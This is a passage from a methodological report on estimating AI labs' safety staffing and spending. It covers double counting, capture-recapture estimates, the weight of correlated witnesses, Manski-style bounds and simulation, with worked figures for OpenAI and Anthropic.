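The narrow range for OpenAI is 10 to 35 people. The upper end comes from doubling McAleese's figure of 15 and adding six months of growth. The lower end is a judgement. Kokotajlo's group had shrunk to about 16 before OpenAI dissolved Campbell's team, and nobody has published a count of the new hires who might have replaced those who left.

For the middle scope, the upper limit for OpenAI is Kolter's figure of 200. The lower limit of 100 assumes that the model policy and investigations teams make up no more than half of that total. This seems likely because the other teams he named cover guardrails, evaluations, preparedness and alignment, but a breakdown by team could show that it is wrong. With these ranges, about 0.2 to 0.8 per cent of OpenAI's 4,500 employees do narrow-scope work and about 2 to 4 per cent do middle-scope work.

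McAleese's figures for Anthropic and DeepMind are better used as minimums because his method may have missed whole teams there, as it apparently did at OpenAI. Anthropic's minimum is his figure of 40 plus six months of growth, and DeepMind's is the reader's estimate of 40. The combined upper figure for the two labs comes from the 373, with the error of a fifth described above. No source separates either lab's narrow-scope staff from the rest.

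| Company | Narrow scope | Middle scope | Wide scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10–35 | 100–200 | 200 or more |
| Anthropic | No separate figure | 45 or more | No separate figure |
| Google DeepMind | No separate figure | 40 or more | No separate figure |
| Anthropic and DeepMind together | No separate figure | 85–245 | 95 or more |
| Meta | No separate figure | 5 or more | No separate figure |
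| xAI | No separate figure | 2–3, scope undefined | No separate figure |

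## Removing double counting and shared sources

Adding up staff counts, budgets or papers from several organisations can overstate the total, because more than one organisation may count the same person, dollar or paper. Evidence can overlap too, so two newspaper reports that rely on the same witness are little stronger as evidence than one.

### People on more than one list

McAleese's technical list originally had two rows for Apart Research, one with 10 FTEs and one with 40. A reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* asked whether one row was the core team and the other the volunteers at its hackathons. McAleese replied that he was pretty sure it was a mistake. His corrected table has a single row of 30 FTEs, 20 fewer than the original two rows combined. Deleting one of those rows would have left 10 or 40 instead.

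Five active organisations appear in both his technical and his governance tables. Adding an organisation's two rows is correct if they describe different people.

| Organisation | Technical FTEs | Governance FTEs | Categories | More likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 | Language model safety; governance | Split |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 | Technical research; governance | Split |
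| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 25 | Evaluations; governance | Split |
| Center for AI Safety | 5 | 5 | Technical research; advocacy | Split |
| Epoch AI | 5 | 20 | Forecasting; forecasting | Unclear |

Epoch AI is the doubtful case because both of its rows describe forecasting. An analyst could check by comparing the sum of the two rows with its total staff in September 2025. If only about 20 people worked there, McAleese probably counted 5 of them twice.

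Double counting can inflate the total by at most the smaller entry in each pair. Those entries sum to 55 FTEs, or 5 per cent of the 1,093 active FTEs in the two tables. The possible error is small for the whole field but can be large for a single company. With the maximum duplication removed, OpenAI's count would fall from 25 FTEs to 15.

People with two affiliations are harder to spot than repeated rows. McAleese's 2022 count at first included writers on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, as well as each organisation's staff. A reader checked who had written that year's top posts and found that four or five of them already worked for organisations on the list. McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted in the previous six months or so and made a new estimate of about 80 independent researchers and others he had not yet counted. Checking names is the surest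 way to remove overlap, but it is impossible with a total that comes without names, such as Kolter's 200.

Many official statisticians follow the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, a guide to measuring research and development, under which nobody can count as more than one full-time equivalent (FTE) in a year. A researcher who splits the week evenly between a lab and a university adds two to a sum of headcounts but only one to a sum of FTEs. If both employers list the researcher as full-time, the analyst has to reduce the researcher's total to one FTE.

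The OECD also prefers headcounts for a single date to counts of everyone who worked during a year. Someone who moves from one lab to another in June would be in both labs' annual totals.

The organisation that manages a contractor's work counts that contractor. If a lab hires testers from an outside firm and runs them as part of its own team, the lab counts them and the firm leaves them out. The firm counts the people who carry out a separate study ordered by the lab. McAleese lists 31 FTEs at METR and 19 at Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI models. Before adding them to a lab's own count, an analyst would need to know whether the lab had already included any of them.

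### Grants, chips and rent

Money can appear twice when one organisation pays another to do research. Suppose a company, Lab D, spends $50 million on its own safety research and gives a university $10 million for more. Lab D reports $60 million of safety spending and the university reports $10 million of safety research. Adding the two figures gives $70 million, although only $60 million of research took place.

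The OECD avoids this by separating the research an organisation performs from the research it funds elsewhere.

| | Lab D | University | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research performed | $50 million | $10 million | $60 million |
| Research funded | $60 million | None | $60 million |

Either row gives the right total, but an analyst must not take Lab D's figure from one row and the university's from the other. For national totals, the OECD recommends using reports from the organisations that do the research, which know best what the money paid for, in which year, and who supplied it. For a company's safety investment, the funding row may be more suitable if the grant pays for work that meets the stated definition of safety.

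The two organisations may also record the grant in different years. Lab D might enter all $10 million in its 2026 accounts while the university spends it evenly over three years. The university would then report about $3.3 million for 2026, and the two figures would seem to contradict each other.

Chips can also be counted twice if an estimate adds their purchase price to their depreciation. If Lab D buys $100 million of chips and writes off their cost over four years, its accounts will show a $100 million purchase and then $25 million of depreciation a year. The OECD counts the purchase and leaves out the depreciation.

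When a lab rents chips from a cloud company, the rent pays for at least part of what the cloud company spent on them. Under the OECD's rule for shared research facilities, users report the charges they pay, and the owner leaves out any running costs those charges cover. An analyst adding up spending by OpenAI and Microsoft would need a similar rule.

### Work with two purposes

Work that makes a model both safer and more useful can appear in two budgets at the same company. Suppose Lab D spends $30 million training its model to follow instructions more faithfully, and both the safety team and the product team report the full amount. An analyst who adds up all the teams' budgets will overstate the company's total spending by $30 million.

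When buildings and equipment have several uses and none is dominant, the OECD recommends dividing the cost, for example by the number of people using them for research. If 10 of the 30 people on Lab D's project belong to the safety team, this method would assign $10 million to safety. The total would then be right, but the division is somewhat artificial because a single training run can serve both purposes at once, unlike a laboratory where two teams can use different rooms.

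It is usually better to report mixed work on a separate line. If Lab D spends another $50 million on work purely for safety, its safety investment is between $50 million and $80 million, depending on how much of the mixed work counts. Anthropic's rule of excluding mixed work would produce the lower figure.

Papers with authors from several institutions can also be counted more than once. If every institution gets full credit, a paper by two researchers at OpenAI, one at Anthropic and one at Stanford counts as three papers. Strauss and colleagues instead divide the credit by author, so OpenAI gets half a paper and the other two get a quarter each. They also give each author only one affiliation, choosing an institution in their sample where possible. A professor with a part-time job at Google and a main post at a university outside the sample therefore counts entirely towards Google.

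Dividing credit among co-authors shrank their sample by about two-fifths, but not all of that reduction came from removing double counting. A paper with one author from OpenAI and three from outside the sample counts as a quarter of a paper, even if it was originally counted only once.

### Estimating who is missing from two lists

Overlap can also help an analyst estimate how many people are missing from both lists. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecologists, who mark and release some animals and later check how many in a second catch are marked. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how many cases are missing from their registers.

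Suppose an analyst finds 60 names on a lab's team pages and 80 on its safety papers, with 40 names on both lists. These numbers are invented. Together the lists contain 100 different people. Half of the 80 authors are on the team pages. If the team pages also cover half of all the lab's safety staff, then the 60 people on them are half of the total, which must be 120. In general, if the lists have *n*₁ and *n*₂ names and share *m* of them, the estimated total *N* is:

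*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m* = 60 × 80 ÷ 40 = 120

About 20 people are therefore on neither list. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses a version of the formula that corrects for small samples, which gives 119.5 here. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval is about 105 to 134. It accounts only for chance, and the estimate also relies on four assumptions.

- Nobody joins or leaves the population. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* met this condition easily because everyone in the population was dead. AI researchers often change jobs. If 20 of the 80 authors had left before the analyst read the team pages, and none of them was among the 40 shared names, the total should be 60 × 60 ÷ 40, or 90.
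- The analyst matches names correctly. Missing 5 of the 40 matches, perhaps because some people publish under a different name, would raise the estimate to 137.
- Being on one list does not affect a person's chance of being on the other. A lab that adds researchers to its team page when they publish would break this rule.
- Everyone has the same chance of being on a given list.

The last assumption is especially doubtful at AI companies, where researchers are easier to find than the engineers who maintain safety filters. *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) notes that such differences can make two lists dependent even when being on one list doesn't change any individual's chance of being on the other.

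Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers and 100 safety engineers. Each researcher has a 60 per cent chance of being on each list, and each engineer has a 10 per cent chance. On average, each list will have 70 names and the two will share 37, of which 36 are researchers. The formula gives a total of about 132, but the true total is 200. Applying it to researchers and engineers separately gives the correct figure of 100 for each group. An analyst who can tell the two groups apart should therefore estimate them separately. In practice, though, the estimate for engineers would be very unstable, because only about one engineer would be on both lists.

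*On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) reports that the two-list formula often gives too low a total in public health and demography because people on one list are more likely to be on the other. People on one list can also be less likely to be on the other. For example, if a lab's team pages named only policy staff and its papers had only technical authors, the overlap would be tiny and the estimate far too high.

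*Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) replaces the assumption of independence with a range of possible dependence, measured by an odds ratio. In the example with 60 and 80 names, 40 of the people on the team pages have written papers and 20 have not, so their odds of authorship are 2 to 1. An odds ratio of 1 means the odds are the same for people who are not on the team pages. A ratio of 4 means their odds are a quarter as high, or 1 to 2. Since 40 authors are not on the team pages, 80 people would then be on neither list.

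| Odds ratio | People on neither list | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 110 |
| 1 | 20 | 120 |
| 2 | 40 | 140 |
| 4 | 80 | 180 |

A ratio above 1 is more plausible for an AI company because visible researchers tend to appear on both lists. The estimate of 120 would then be too low, but two lists are not enough to calculate by how much. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three lists for this reason.

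A third list makes it possible to estimate some of the dependence between lists, but the result can be unstable. In an illustration by Sun and colleagues, 51 of 100 people appear on at least one of three lists, and only one person is on all three. Assuming the only dependence is between pairs of lists, the three-list formula gives a total of about 125. With two people on all three lists, it would have given 200.

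McAleese combined his sources into one guess for each organisation, so an analyst would have to collect the names again to use capture-recapture for OpenAI. Even then, the estimate would leave out people who had no chance of appearing on any list. If that includes most of the staff who run OpenAI's filters, capture-recapture could correct McAleese's count of researchers and still give a total far below Kolter's 200.

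### Several reports from the same witnesses

The reports that OpenAI denied its Superalignment team compute may also overlap. Nex AI News' *OpenAI created a team to control ‘superintelligent’ AI* (2024) carried the story on 18 May, citing one person from the team. Kahn published his account three days later, citing about six people. Quartz then repeated his findings, attributing them to Fortune. The New Yorker's report followed in 2026.

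The four reports may draw on as few as six people. Quartz adds no new sources, and the person in the first report and any of the New Yorker's sources could be among Kahn's six.

The pool of possible witnesses was small. A commenter on McAleese's 2022 post cited Leike as saying that the team had about 20 people. If both publications drew their witnesses at random from those 20, and the New Yorker spoke to four (an invented number), the chance that they shared at least one witness would be 79 per cent. If another 20 people at OpenAI knew enough to be witnesses, the chance would fall to 49 per cent.

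Reporters probably interview the same people more often than they would if they chose at random, because they look for people who are willing to talk, and former employees are often the easiest to approach. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) named many of the safety researchers who had left OpenAI, so any later reporter could have started with the same names.

Estimates can share sources too. In December 2022 the charity 80,000 Hours raised its estimate of how many people work on AI existential risk from 300 to 400, the same as McAleese's total. But the new figure was an average of three estimates, one of which was McAleese's with small changes. Applying the same method to the other two gives about 460. The two published figures therefore agree partly because both use McAleese's count.

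Government statistics can also have this problem. The OECD warns that business research surveys and administrative records are connected by data processing methods that "feed on each other". If both show the same rise in spending, the records may not be an independent check on the surveys.

### What six witnesses are worth

Even six different people may provide much less evidence than six independent sources. Suppose *n* witnesses each estimate the team's share of OpenAI's compute, and their errors are of similar size. Let *r* be the correlation between any two witnesses' errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. If the errors are unrelated, averaging the estimates divides the variance, or average squared error, by *n*. If they are correlated, the variance of the average is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n* times that of a single estimate. The effective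 number of independent sources is therefore:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Correlation of errors | Six witnesses are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 |

If witnesses' errors had a correlation of 0.5, a hundred witnesses would be worth slightly less than two independent ones. Six colleagues would be worth 1.71 independent witnesses, and adding a seventh would raise that to 1.75. Adding instead a document as accurate as one witness, but with unrelated errors, could raise it to about 2.7.

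The correlation is between the witnesses' errors, not their answers. Honest witnesses who all saw the same budget should agree, and their agreement is no reason to discount them. But suppose a team leader tells five colleagues that the team has 2 per cent of the company's compute, when the true figure is 4 per cent. If all five repeat this to a reporter, their errors are identical and they count as one source. If each had worked out a figure from the experiments they had run, their errors would differ and their agreement would be stronger evidence.

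The formula is for numerical estimates, so it suits the New Yorker's 1 to 2 per cent better than the claim in Fortune that the team never got close to 20 per cent. A witness who thought the team had 2 per cent when it really had 6 per cent would be quite wrong about the number but still right that it was far short of 20. One well-placed witness might therefore be enough to support Fortune's claim, while the exact percentage needs better evidence.

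### Judging dependence from outside

An outside analyst can begin with how a report describes its sources. Quartz, for example, names Fortune. When a report cites only "people familiar with" a subject, the analyst should look for clues about their jobs. Six members of one research team probably heard much of the same information from the same managers. Someone who allocated compute across the company would have had separate access to the facts.

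Disagreement between witnesses can be a sign that their accounts are independent. Kahn's sources, for example, differed over when the shortage of compute began, which suggests that they were not all repeating one prepared story. Two reports that make the same mistake, such as giving the same wrong date for a meeting, probably rely on the same person or document.

Documents can corroborate memories only of the events they describe. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a New Yorker passage that draws on notes kept by Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. The passage concerns a dispute over a deal with Microsoft, years before OpenAI announced the Superalignment team. The notes therefore support the magazine's account of that dispute but do not confirm its figure for the team's compute.

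The analyst can also ask the reporters how many of their sources saw the compute budget themselves, or whether any had already spoken to another publication. Reporters who have promised anonymity may still be able to answer. A refusal is not evidence of overlap, because even a small detail could identify someone in a group of 20.

Without such answers, nobody outside the two publications can know how many witnesses they shared. The correlation between the witnesses' errors is even harder to measure, because that would require knowing the true figure. The analyst has to choose a range for it and say that the range is a judgement. With a correlation between 0.2 and 0.8, Kahn's six witnesses count as between 1.2 and 3 independent sources. Adding four entirely new witnesses from the New Yorker would raise the upper figure only to 3.6 and leave the lower one at about 1.2.

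## Setting upper and lower bounds on safety spending

Any single figure for a company's safety spending is based partly on guesses, so it is safer to begin with bounds. If the stated assumptions hold, the true figure cannot be above the upper bound or below the lower bound. For example, a company's total spending is an upper bound on its safety spending. This bound is very loose, but it depends only on the accounts being right.

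### Worst-case bounds on a staff count

The economist Charles Manski is known for a method of setting bounds when some data are missing. The analyst calculates the answer twice, filling every gap first with the lowest possible value and then with the highest. The true answer must lie between the two results.

Suppose a company called Lab E has 4,000 staff. An analyst has verified that 150 work on safety and 3,200 do other work, but cannot classify the remaining 650, perhaps because their profiles give only a vague title such as "member of technical staff". If none of the 650 work on safety, the safety share is 150 ÷ 4,000, or 3.75 per cent. If all of them do, it is 800 ÷ 4,000, or 20 per cent.

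More generally, let *k* be the verified safety staff as a share of all staff, *u* the unclassified staff as a share of all staff, and *p* the unknown proportion of the unclassified who work on safety. Then:

safety share = *k* + *u* × *p*

For Lab E, *k* is 3.75 per cent, *u* is 16.25 per cent, and *p* could be anything from 0 to 1. The width of the range always equals *u*, so classifying 40 more people narrows it by one percentage point. Repeating the count won't narrow it, because a second analyst with the same profiles would be left with the same 650 unclassified people.

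Even worst-case bounds hold only if the verified counts are right. If 64 of the 3,200 staff counted as "other" actually work on safety, the upper bound rises from 20 to 21.6 per cent.

### How assumptions narrow the range

To narrow the range without more data, an analyst has to assume what share of the 650 unclassified people work on safety. One point of comparison is the share among the 3,350 classified people, which is about 4.5 per cent.

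| Assumption about the 650 unclassified staff | Safety share of all staff |
|---|---|
| None | 3.75–20% |
| No more than half work on safety | 3.75–11.9% |
| Safety work is no more common than among classified staff | 3.75–4.5% |
| Safety work is exactly as common as among classified staff | 4.5% |

In *Econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty*, Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility: the more an analyst assumes, the less reason others have to believe the result. Most people would accept that no more than half of the 650 people work on safety, since Lab E's main business is building and selling AI. The assumptions in the last two rows are probably false, though they look harmless. Salespeople and recruiters are easy to classify from their job titles, which leaves mostly engineers and researchers, who are more likely to work on safety.

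Another analyst might therefore assume that safety work is at least as common among the 650 as among everyone else. That gives a range of 4.5 to 20 per cent, which overlaps the range in the third row only at 4.5 per cent. The two analysts have the same data, and their ranges differ only because they made different assumptions.

An analyst can replace an assumption with a small amount of new evidence. If the analyst contacts 65 of the 650 at random and learns that 13 work on safety, the best estimate for the company becomes 280 safety staff, or 7 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of about 5.7 to 8.3 per cent. These figures are reliable only if nearly everyone answers, because safety staff may be more willing than others to discuss their work.

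We can also test an upper bound by asking what would have to be true for it to be wrong. For the safety share to reach 10 per cent, 250 of the 650, or 38 per cent, would have to work on safety. Readers who find that implausible can accept that the share is below 10 per cent without agreeing on a best guess.

### Turning staff into money

To get from staff to spending, the analyst needs a cost per person and an estimate of the compute used for safety:

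spending = safety staff × cost per person + research compute × safety share

The safety share here is a share of research compute, not of staff. Suppose Lab E spends $5 billion a year on research compute, safety work uses between 1 and 10 per cent of that, and each person at the lab costs between $0.5 million and $1 million a year.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 150 | 800 |
| Cost per person | $0.5 million | $1 million |
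| Cost of safety staff | $75 million | $800 million |
| Safety share of research compute | 1% | 10% |
| Cost of safety compute | $50 million | $500 million |
| Total | $125 million | $1.3 billion |

The high total is more than ten times the low one. To find which input contributes most to this gap, the analyst can fix each input at its midpoint in turn and see how much the range narrows.

| Input fixed at its midpoint | New range | Reduction in width |
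|---|---|---|
| Safety staff (475) | $288–975 million | $488 million |
| Safety share of research compute (5.5%) | $350–1,075 million | $450 million |
| Cost per person ($0.75 million) | $163–1,100 million | $238 million |

Uncertainty about the number of safety staff widens the range for Lab E the most, followed closely by uncertainty about the share of compute used for safety. But this order depends on the compute budget. If Lab E spent $50 billion on research compute, uncertainty about the safety share would add $4.5 billion to the width of the range, and uncertainty about staff would hardly matter.

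### Why a simulation gives a narrower range

Lab E's safety spending could be $1.3 billion only if all three inputs are at their highest values. If the inputs are independent and each has a one-in-ten chance of being in the top tenth of its range, the chance that all three are in the top tenth is one in a thousand.

A simulation takes this into account by picking a random value for each input, calculating the total, and repeating the process thousands of times. If every value within each range is equally likely and the inputs are independent, 90 per cent of the totals for Lab E fall between about $300 million and $985 million. That range is about three-fifths as wide as the one from multiplying the extremes.

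Epoch AI uses this method, known as Monte Carlo simulation, to estimate how much computing power each developer has. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) gives the median and the 5th-to-95th percentile range of the simulated results, and describes the inputs as involving "some guesswork". In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the range for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 is around 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents. The range is this wide because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products.

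A simulation gives a narrower range than the bounds because it assumes how likely each value is and that the inputs are independent. Independence is doubtful for safety spending. Someone who defines safety broadly will count more staff and more compute, so those two inputs tend to be high or low together. If all three of Lab E's inputs rose and fell together, the middle 90 per cent of totals would run from about $170 million to $1.23 billion, a range almost as wide as the bounds.

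Even with the right assumptions, one simulated total in ten falls outside the 90 per cent range, so the ends of that range are not the least and most that a lab could be spending.

### Anthropic's accounts as a cap

For Anthropic, real accounts can replace some of the invented inputs. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. It warned on the cover that the information "is not complete and may be changed", and amended the document a week later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amendment added third-quarter results.

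The table's figures come from Rijo, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), and 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese news report. Total operating costs are revenue plus the operating loss.

| | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.29 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.69 billion | $0.57 billion |
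| Total operating costs | $16.98 billion | $17.52 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | $9.9 billion |

EconoTimes also reports personnel expenses of $3.15 billion for the first half of the year and a workforce of about 5,300 at the end of September. The personnel and compute figures are company-wide totals, with no separate amount for research or safety.

Total operating spending still sets an upper bound: however safety is defined, Anthropic's operating spending on it in the first half of 2026 cannot have exceeded $17 billion. This cap is slightly less firm than one from audited full-year accounts because, as Rijo notes, the interim statements are unaudited. For 2025, Parekh's newsletter post about the filing, *AI* (2026), gives revenue of $4.6 billion and a loss of $7.7 billion. These figures imply costs of about $12.3 billion, including financing, unless gains elsewhere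 offset some of them.

An analyst can lower the upper bound by removing costs that were clearly not for the company's own safety work. Anthropic's third-quarter costs include $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for its donation-matching programme. Removing them lowers that quarter's bound from $17.5 billion to $15.5 billion. The roughly $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases that Rijo reports do not belong in the calculation at all, because most of that money pays for computing power in later years.

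The accounts also imply a minimum average cost per employee. Anthropic was growing quickly, so it presumably had fewer than 5,300 staff in the first half of the year. Its personnel expenses therefore came to more than $595,000 per person for six months, or about $1.2 million a year, which is above the whole range used for Lab E. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic attributed $1.9 billion of the increase over the previous year to stock-based compensation, so this made up at least 60 per cent of personnel expenses. Counting only cash therefore gives a much lower estimate of what safety staff cost.

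A company may have reason to stress its safety spending to one audience and play it down to another. Anthropic's September figures on its research compute were for the public and governments, while the prospectus was for investors, who may see safety as a cost. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, accuses the company of "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" in the prospectus. Such downplaying would not affect the audited totals, but it would matter if a later filing included a figure for safety.

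### A narrower range for Anthropic

Since the accounts give total personnel expenses, the analyst can multiply them by the safety share of staff without estimating the cost per person. The staff ranges worked out earlier imply that Anthropic had between 45 and about 205 people doing technical safety work in spring 2026. Estimates of its total workforce at about that time were 1,500 and 2,000. Safety staff therefore made up between 2.3 and 13.7 per cent of the workforce and cost $71 million to $431 million in the first half of the year.

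The best evidence on compute is Anthropic's estimate that safety used about 6 per cent of its research and development compute during one week in July. To convert that share into dollars, an analyst needs to know how much of the $8.95 billion went to research and development. In a reconstruction it calls "somewhat speculative", Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025, so research and development took about 60 per cent of the two combined.

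The proportion was probably lower in 2026, because Anthropic was serving far more customers. Parekh calculates that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs fell from $2.51 for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. The calculation below uses a minimum of 30 per cent, a judgement set at half the 2025 figure, and a maximum of 100 per cent, which the proportion cannot exceed.

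| First half of 2026 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of safety staff | $71 million | $431 million |
| Cost of safety compute | $161 million | $537 million |
| Total | $232 million | $968 million |
| Share of operating costs | 1.4% | 5.7% |

This range covers the middle scope, which excludes classifiers and work that advances both safety and capabilities. It is less secure than a worst-case bound because it depends on assumptions, for instance that the week in July was typical of the previous six months and that safety staff cost as much as the average employee.

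It also assumes that 6 per cent of the compute accounts for 6 per cent of the cost, which may not be true when a company pays different prices for similar chips. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute that, according to the filing, "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its longer contracts. If it cost twice as much, the compute for a team that used 6 per cent of the company's total would cost $444 million running only on chips from the longer contracts, and $888 million running only on the short-term ones.

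Anthropic could make the range much narrower without publishing a safety budget. Disclosing what share of its compute spending went to research and development would narrow the range by up to $376 million. Disclosing exact counts of safety staff and total staff would narrow it by another $360 million.

### Epoch AI's estimates of compute spending

OpenAI has published no such filing, so an upper bound on its safety spending has to come from outside estimates. Epoch AI has collected several for both companies, mostly from press reports and testimony.

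| Company | Period | Compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | About $16 billion |
| OpenAI | 2026 (planned) | About $50 billion |
| Anthropic | 2025 | About $6.8 billion |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | About $9 billion |

These estimates can be checked against Anthropic's filing. In May 2026, Epoch AI relayed reports that the company's compute spending would rise from around $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. The filing later gave a total of $8.95 billion for the two quarters, within 1 per cent of the reported figures. Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic's 2025 revenue, $4.5 billion, was also close to the $4.6 billion in the filing.

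Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 costs at $9.7 billion, while the revenue and $7.7 billion loss in Parekh's account imply $12.3 billion. These figures may not conflict, because Epoch AI's excludes interest, tax and depreciation, and the loss may include all three. Anyone who uses the lower figure as an upper bound on safety spending should say so.

The OpenAI estimate has also held up, though nobody has tested it against accounts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) relayed a forecast that OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 would exceed $15 billion, about three times the bill for 2024. Epoch AI later calculated how many chips the $16 billion could have rented at plausible prices, and the result was broadly similar to the number that OpenAI's data centres could power. The power figures came from OpenAI, so they are a largely independent check on the press reports.

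Estimates of OpenAI's safety spending depend far more on the share of compute used for safety than on the number of safety staff. If the company spends $50 billion on compute in 2026, each percentage point is $500 million, while 200 safety staff would cost $400 million even at $2 million each. Without a current figure for the safety share, the worst-case range for OpenAI's safety compute is from almost nothing to the whole $50 billion, and the dispute over its 20 per cent pledge does little to narrow it.

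Google DeepMind's safety spending is harder still to bound, because even its total spending is unclear. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says it is uncertain how much of DeepMind's computing power supports Google's other businesses. An analyst who used all of Google's compute spending as an upper bound would include chips that serve advertisements and cloud customers.

### When two ranges do not overlap

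If two ranges are both valid and describe the same quantity, they must overlap, because the true value lies in both. A gap between them means they describe different quantities or at least one assumption behind them is false.

Epoch AI found an apparent conflict of this kind when comparing Anthropic with OpenAI. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about 74 per cent of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was reportedly just over 40 per cent of OpenAI's. Even if each percentage were wrong by a fifth in either direction, the ranges would not overlap (59 to 88 per cent and 32 to 48 per cent). Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's spending may have increased sharply towards the end of the year. Both figures could then be right, because capacity on the last day of a year can be far above the year's average.

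When the definitions and dates match, the analyst has to look for the faulty assumption. Suppose a former finance officer at Lab E says that the company spends $50 million to $100 million a year on safety, while the formula gives $125 million to $1.3 billion. If the officer meant only pay, there is no conflict, because the formula's staff estimate starts at $75 million. If the officer meant pay and compute, then either the officer is wrong or one of the formula's lower limits is too high. Cutting the minimum cost per person from $0.5 million to $0.3 million, for example, would reduce the lowest total to $95 million and make the ranges overlap.

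The analyst should relax the assumption with the weakest support and tell readers which one it was. If the evidence does not show which assumption is wrong, it is better to publish both ranges and explain the conflict. Using the midpoint of the gap, $112.5 million, would be the worst choice because both the officer and the formula rule it out.

A very small overlap also deserves suspicion. If the officer's range were $50 million to $130 million, the two ranges would overlap only between $125 million and $130 million. A 4 per cent error in the officer's upper figure would eliminate that overlap, so the estimate is less precise than it looks.

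### What wide bounds can refute

A range of $232 million to $968 million is too wide to show whether Anthropic had raised its safety spending by a third, or whether it spends more than OpenAI, so critics could reasonably object that it is of no use. A single best guess would be easier to use but would need stronger assumptions. Manski criticises economists who have "sacrificed credibility in order to draw strong conclusions" by adopting untenable assumptions.

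A wide range can still rule out claims that fall outside it. Bengio and colleagues called on companies to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. One claim to test is that Anthropic's technical safety work already meets that target. The assumptions most favourable to this claim are that safety staff cost the maximum of $431 million, that the company had no other research staff, and that research used only 30 per cent of its compute.

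On those assumptions, Anthropic spent $592 million on safety out of a research budget of $3.1 billion, or 19 per cent. For safety to reach a third of the research budget, research would have to account for less than 12 per cent of the company's compute spending. The claim is therefore almost certainly false for the middle scope without mixed work. It could still be true under a definition that includes mixed work and ethical use.

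A lower bound can also show that an estimate is too low. The EA Crux Project's wiki page puts current worldwide funding for AI safety at about $500 million a year. Anthropic's minimum of $232 million for six months is equivalent to $464 million a year. OpenAI has at least 100 people doing technical safety work, according to the earlier staff ranges, and at $0.5 million each they would add $50 million. The two companies' total would be $514 million, excluding OpenAI's compute, Google DeepMind and universities. The $500 million figure could be for an earlier year or for grants alone, but it cannot be the world's total safety spending in 2026 unless the estimate for Anthropic is too high.

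Falling inside the range does not confirm a claim. If a newspaper reported that Anthropic spends 3 per cent of its costs on safety, that figure would be consistent with the range of 1.4 to 5.7 per cent, but so would 2 or 5 per cent.

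## Combining estimates and stating the uncertainty

An analyst with several figures for one quantity has work to do before averaging them. Medical researchers often average the results of separate studies, and Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has a handbook on how to do it. The handbook's chapter on the subject, *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), begins with the heading "Do not start here!" and warns that an average can badly mislead if reviewers have not first settled the question, selected the studies and considered the bias in each.

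### Whether to combine at all

An analyst can combine two estimates of safety investment if they have the same scope, total and date and come from largely separate sources. Few pairs of published estimates meet all four conditions. For OpenAI, McAleese's estimate of 15 and Kolter's estimate of 200 differ in scope, and Kolter's estimate and the 200 in Olson's total may come from the same source.

The two estimates of Anthropic's total staff in early 2026, 2,000 in February and 1,500 in March, are closer together. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so a company of 1,500 in March would have had to grow to three and a half times its size in about six months. Growth from 2,000 is more plausible, and the 1,500 figure may be out of date. An analyst who wants a cautious range can keep both figures, but 2,000 is a better single estimate than the average of 1,750, which no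 source supports.

Physicists have written rules for this kind of choice. The Particle Data Group, an international collaboration, compiles measurements of particles from thousands of papers and publishes a best value for each property. Its *Review of Particle Physics* (2024) lists reasons for leaving a measurement out of an average, such as that a later result supersedes it, that it depends on other results, or that it was published without a margin of error. The last reason alone would exclude Olson's 373 and Kolter's 200. An analyst who wants to use such figures has to supply a margin and say that it is a judgement.

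In a comparison cited by the Particle Data Group, B. N. Taylor examined several ways to average inconsistent measurements and found that the choice of data can matter more than the method. Taylor also found that the outlying measurement is quite often the correct one, so an analyst should not drop a staff count just because it is far from the others.

### Averaging on a logarithmic scale

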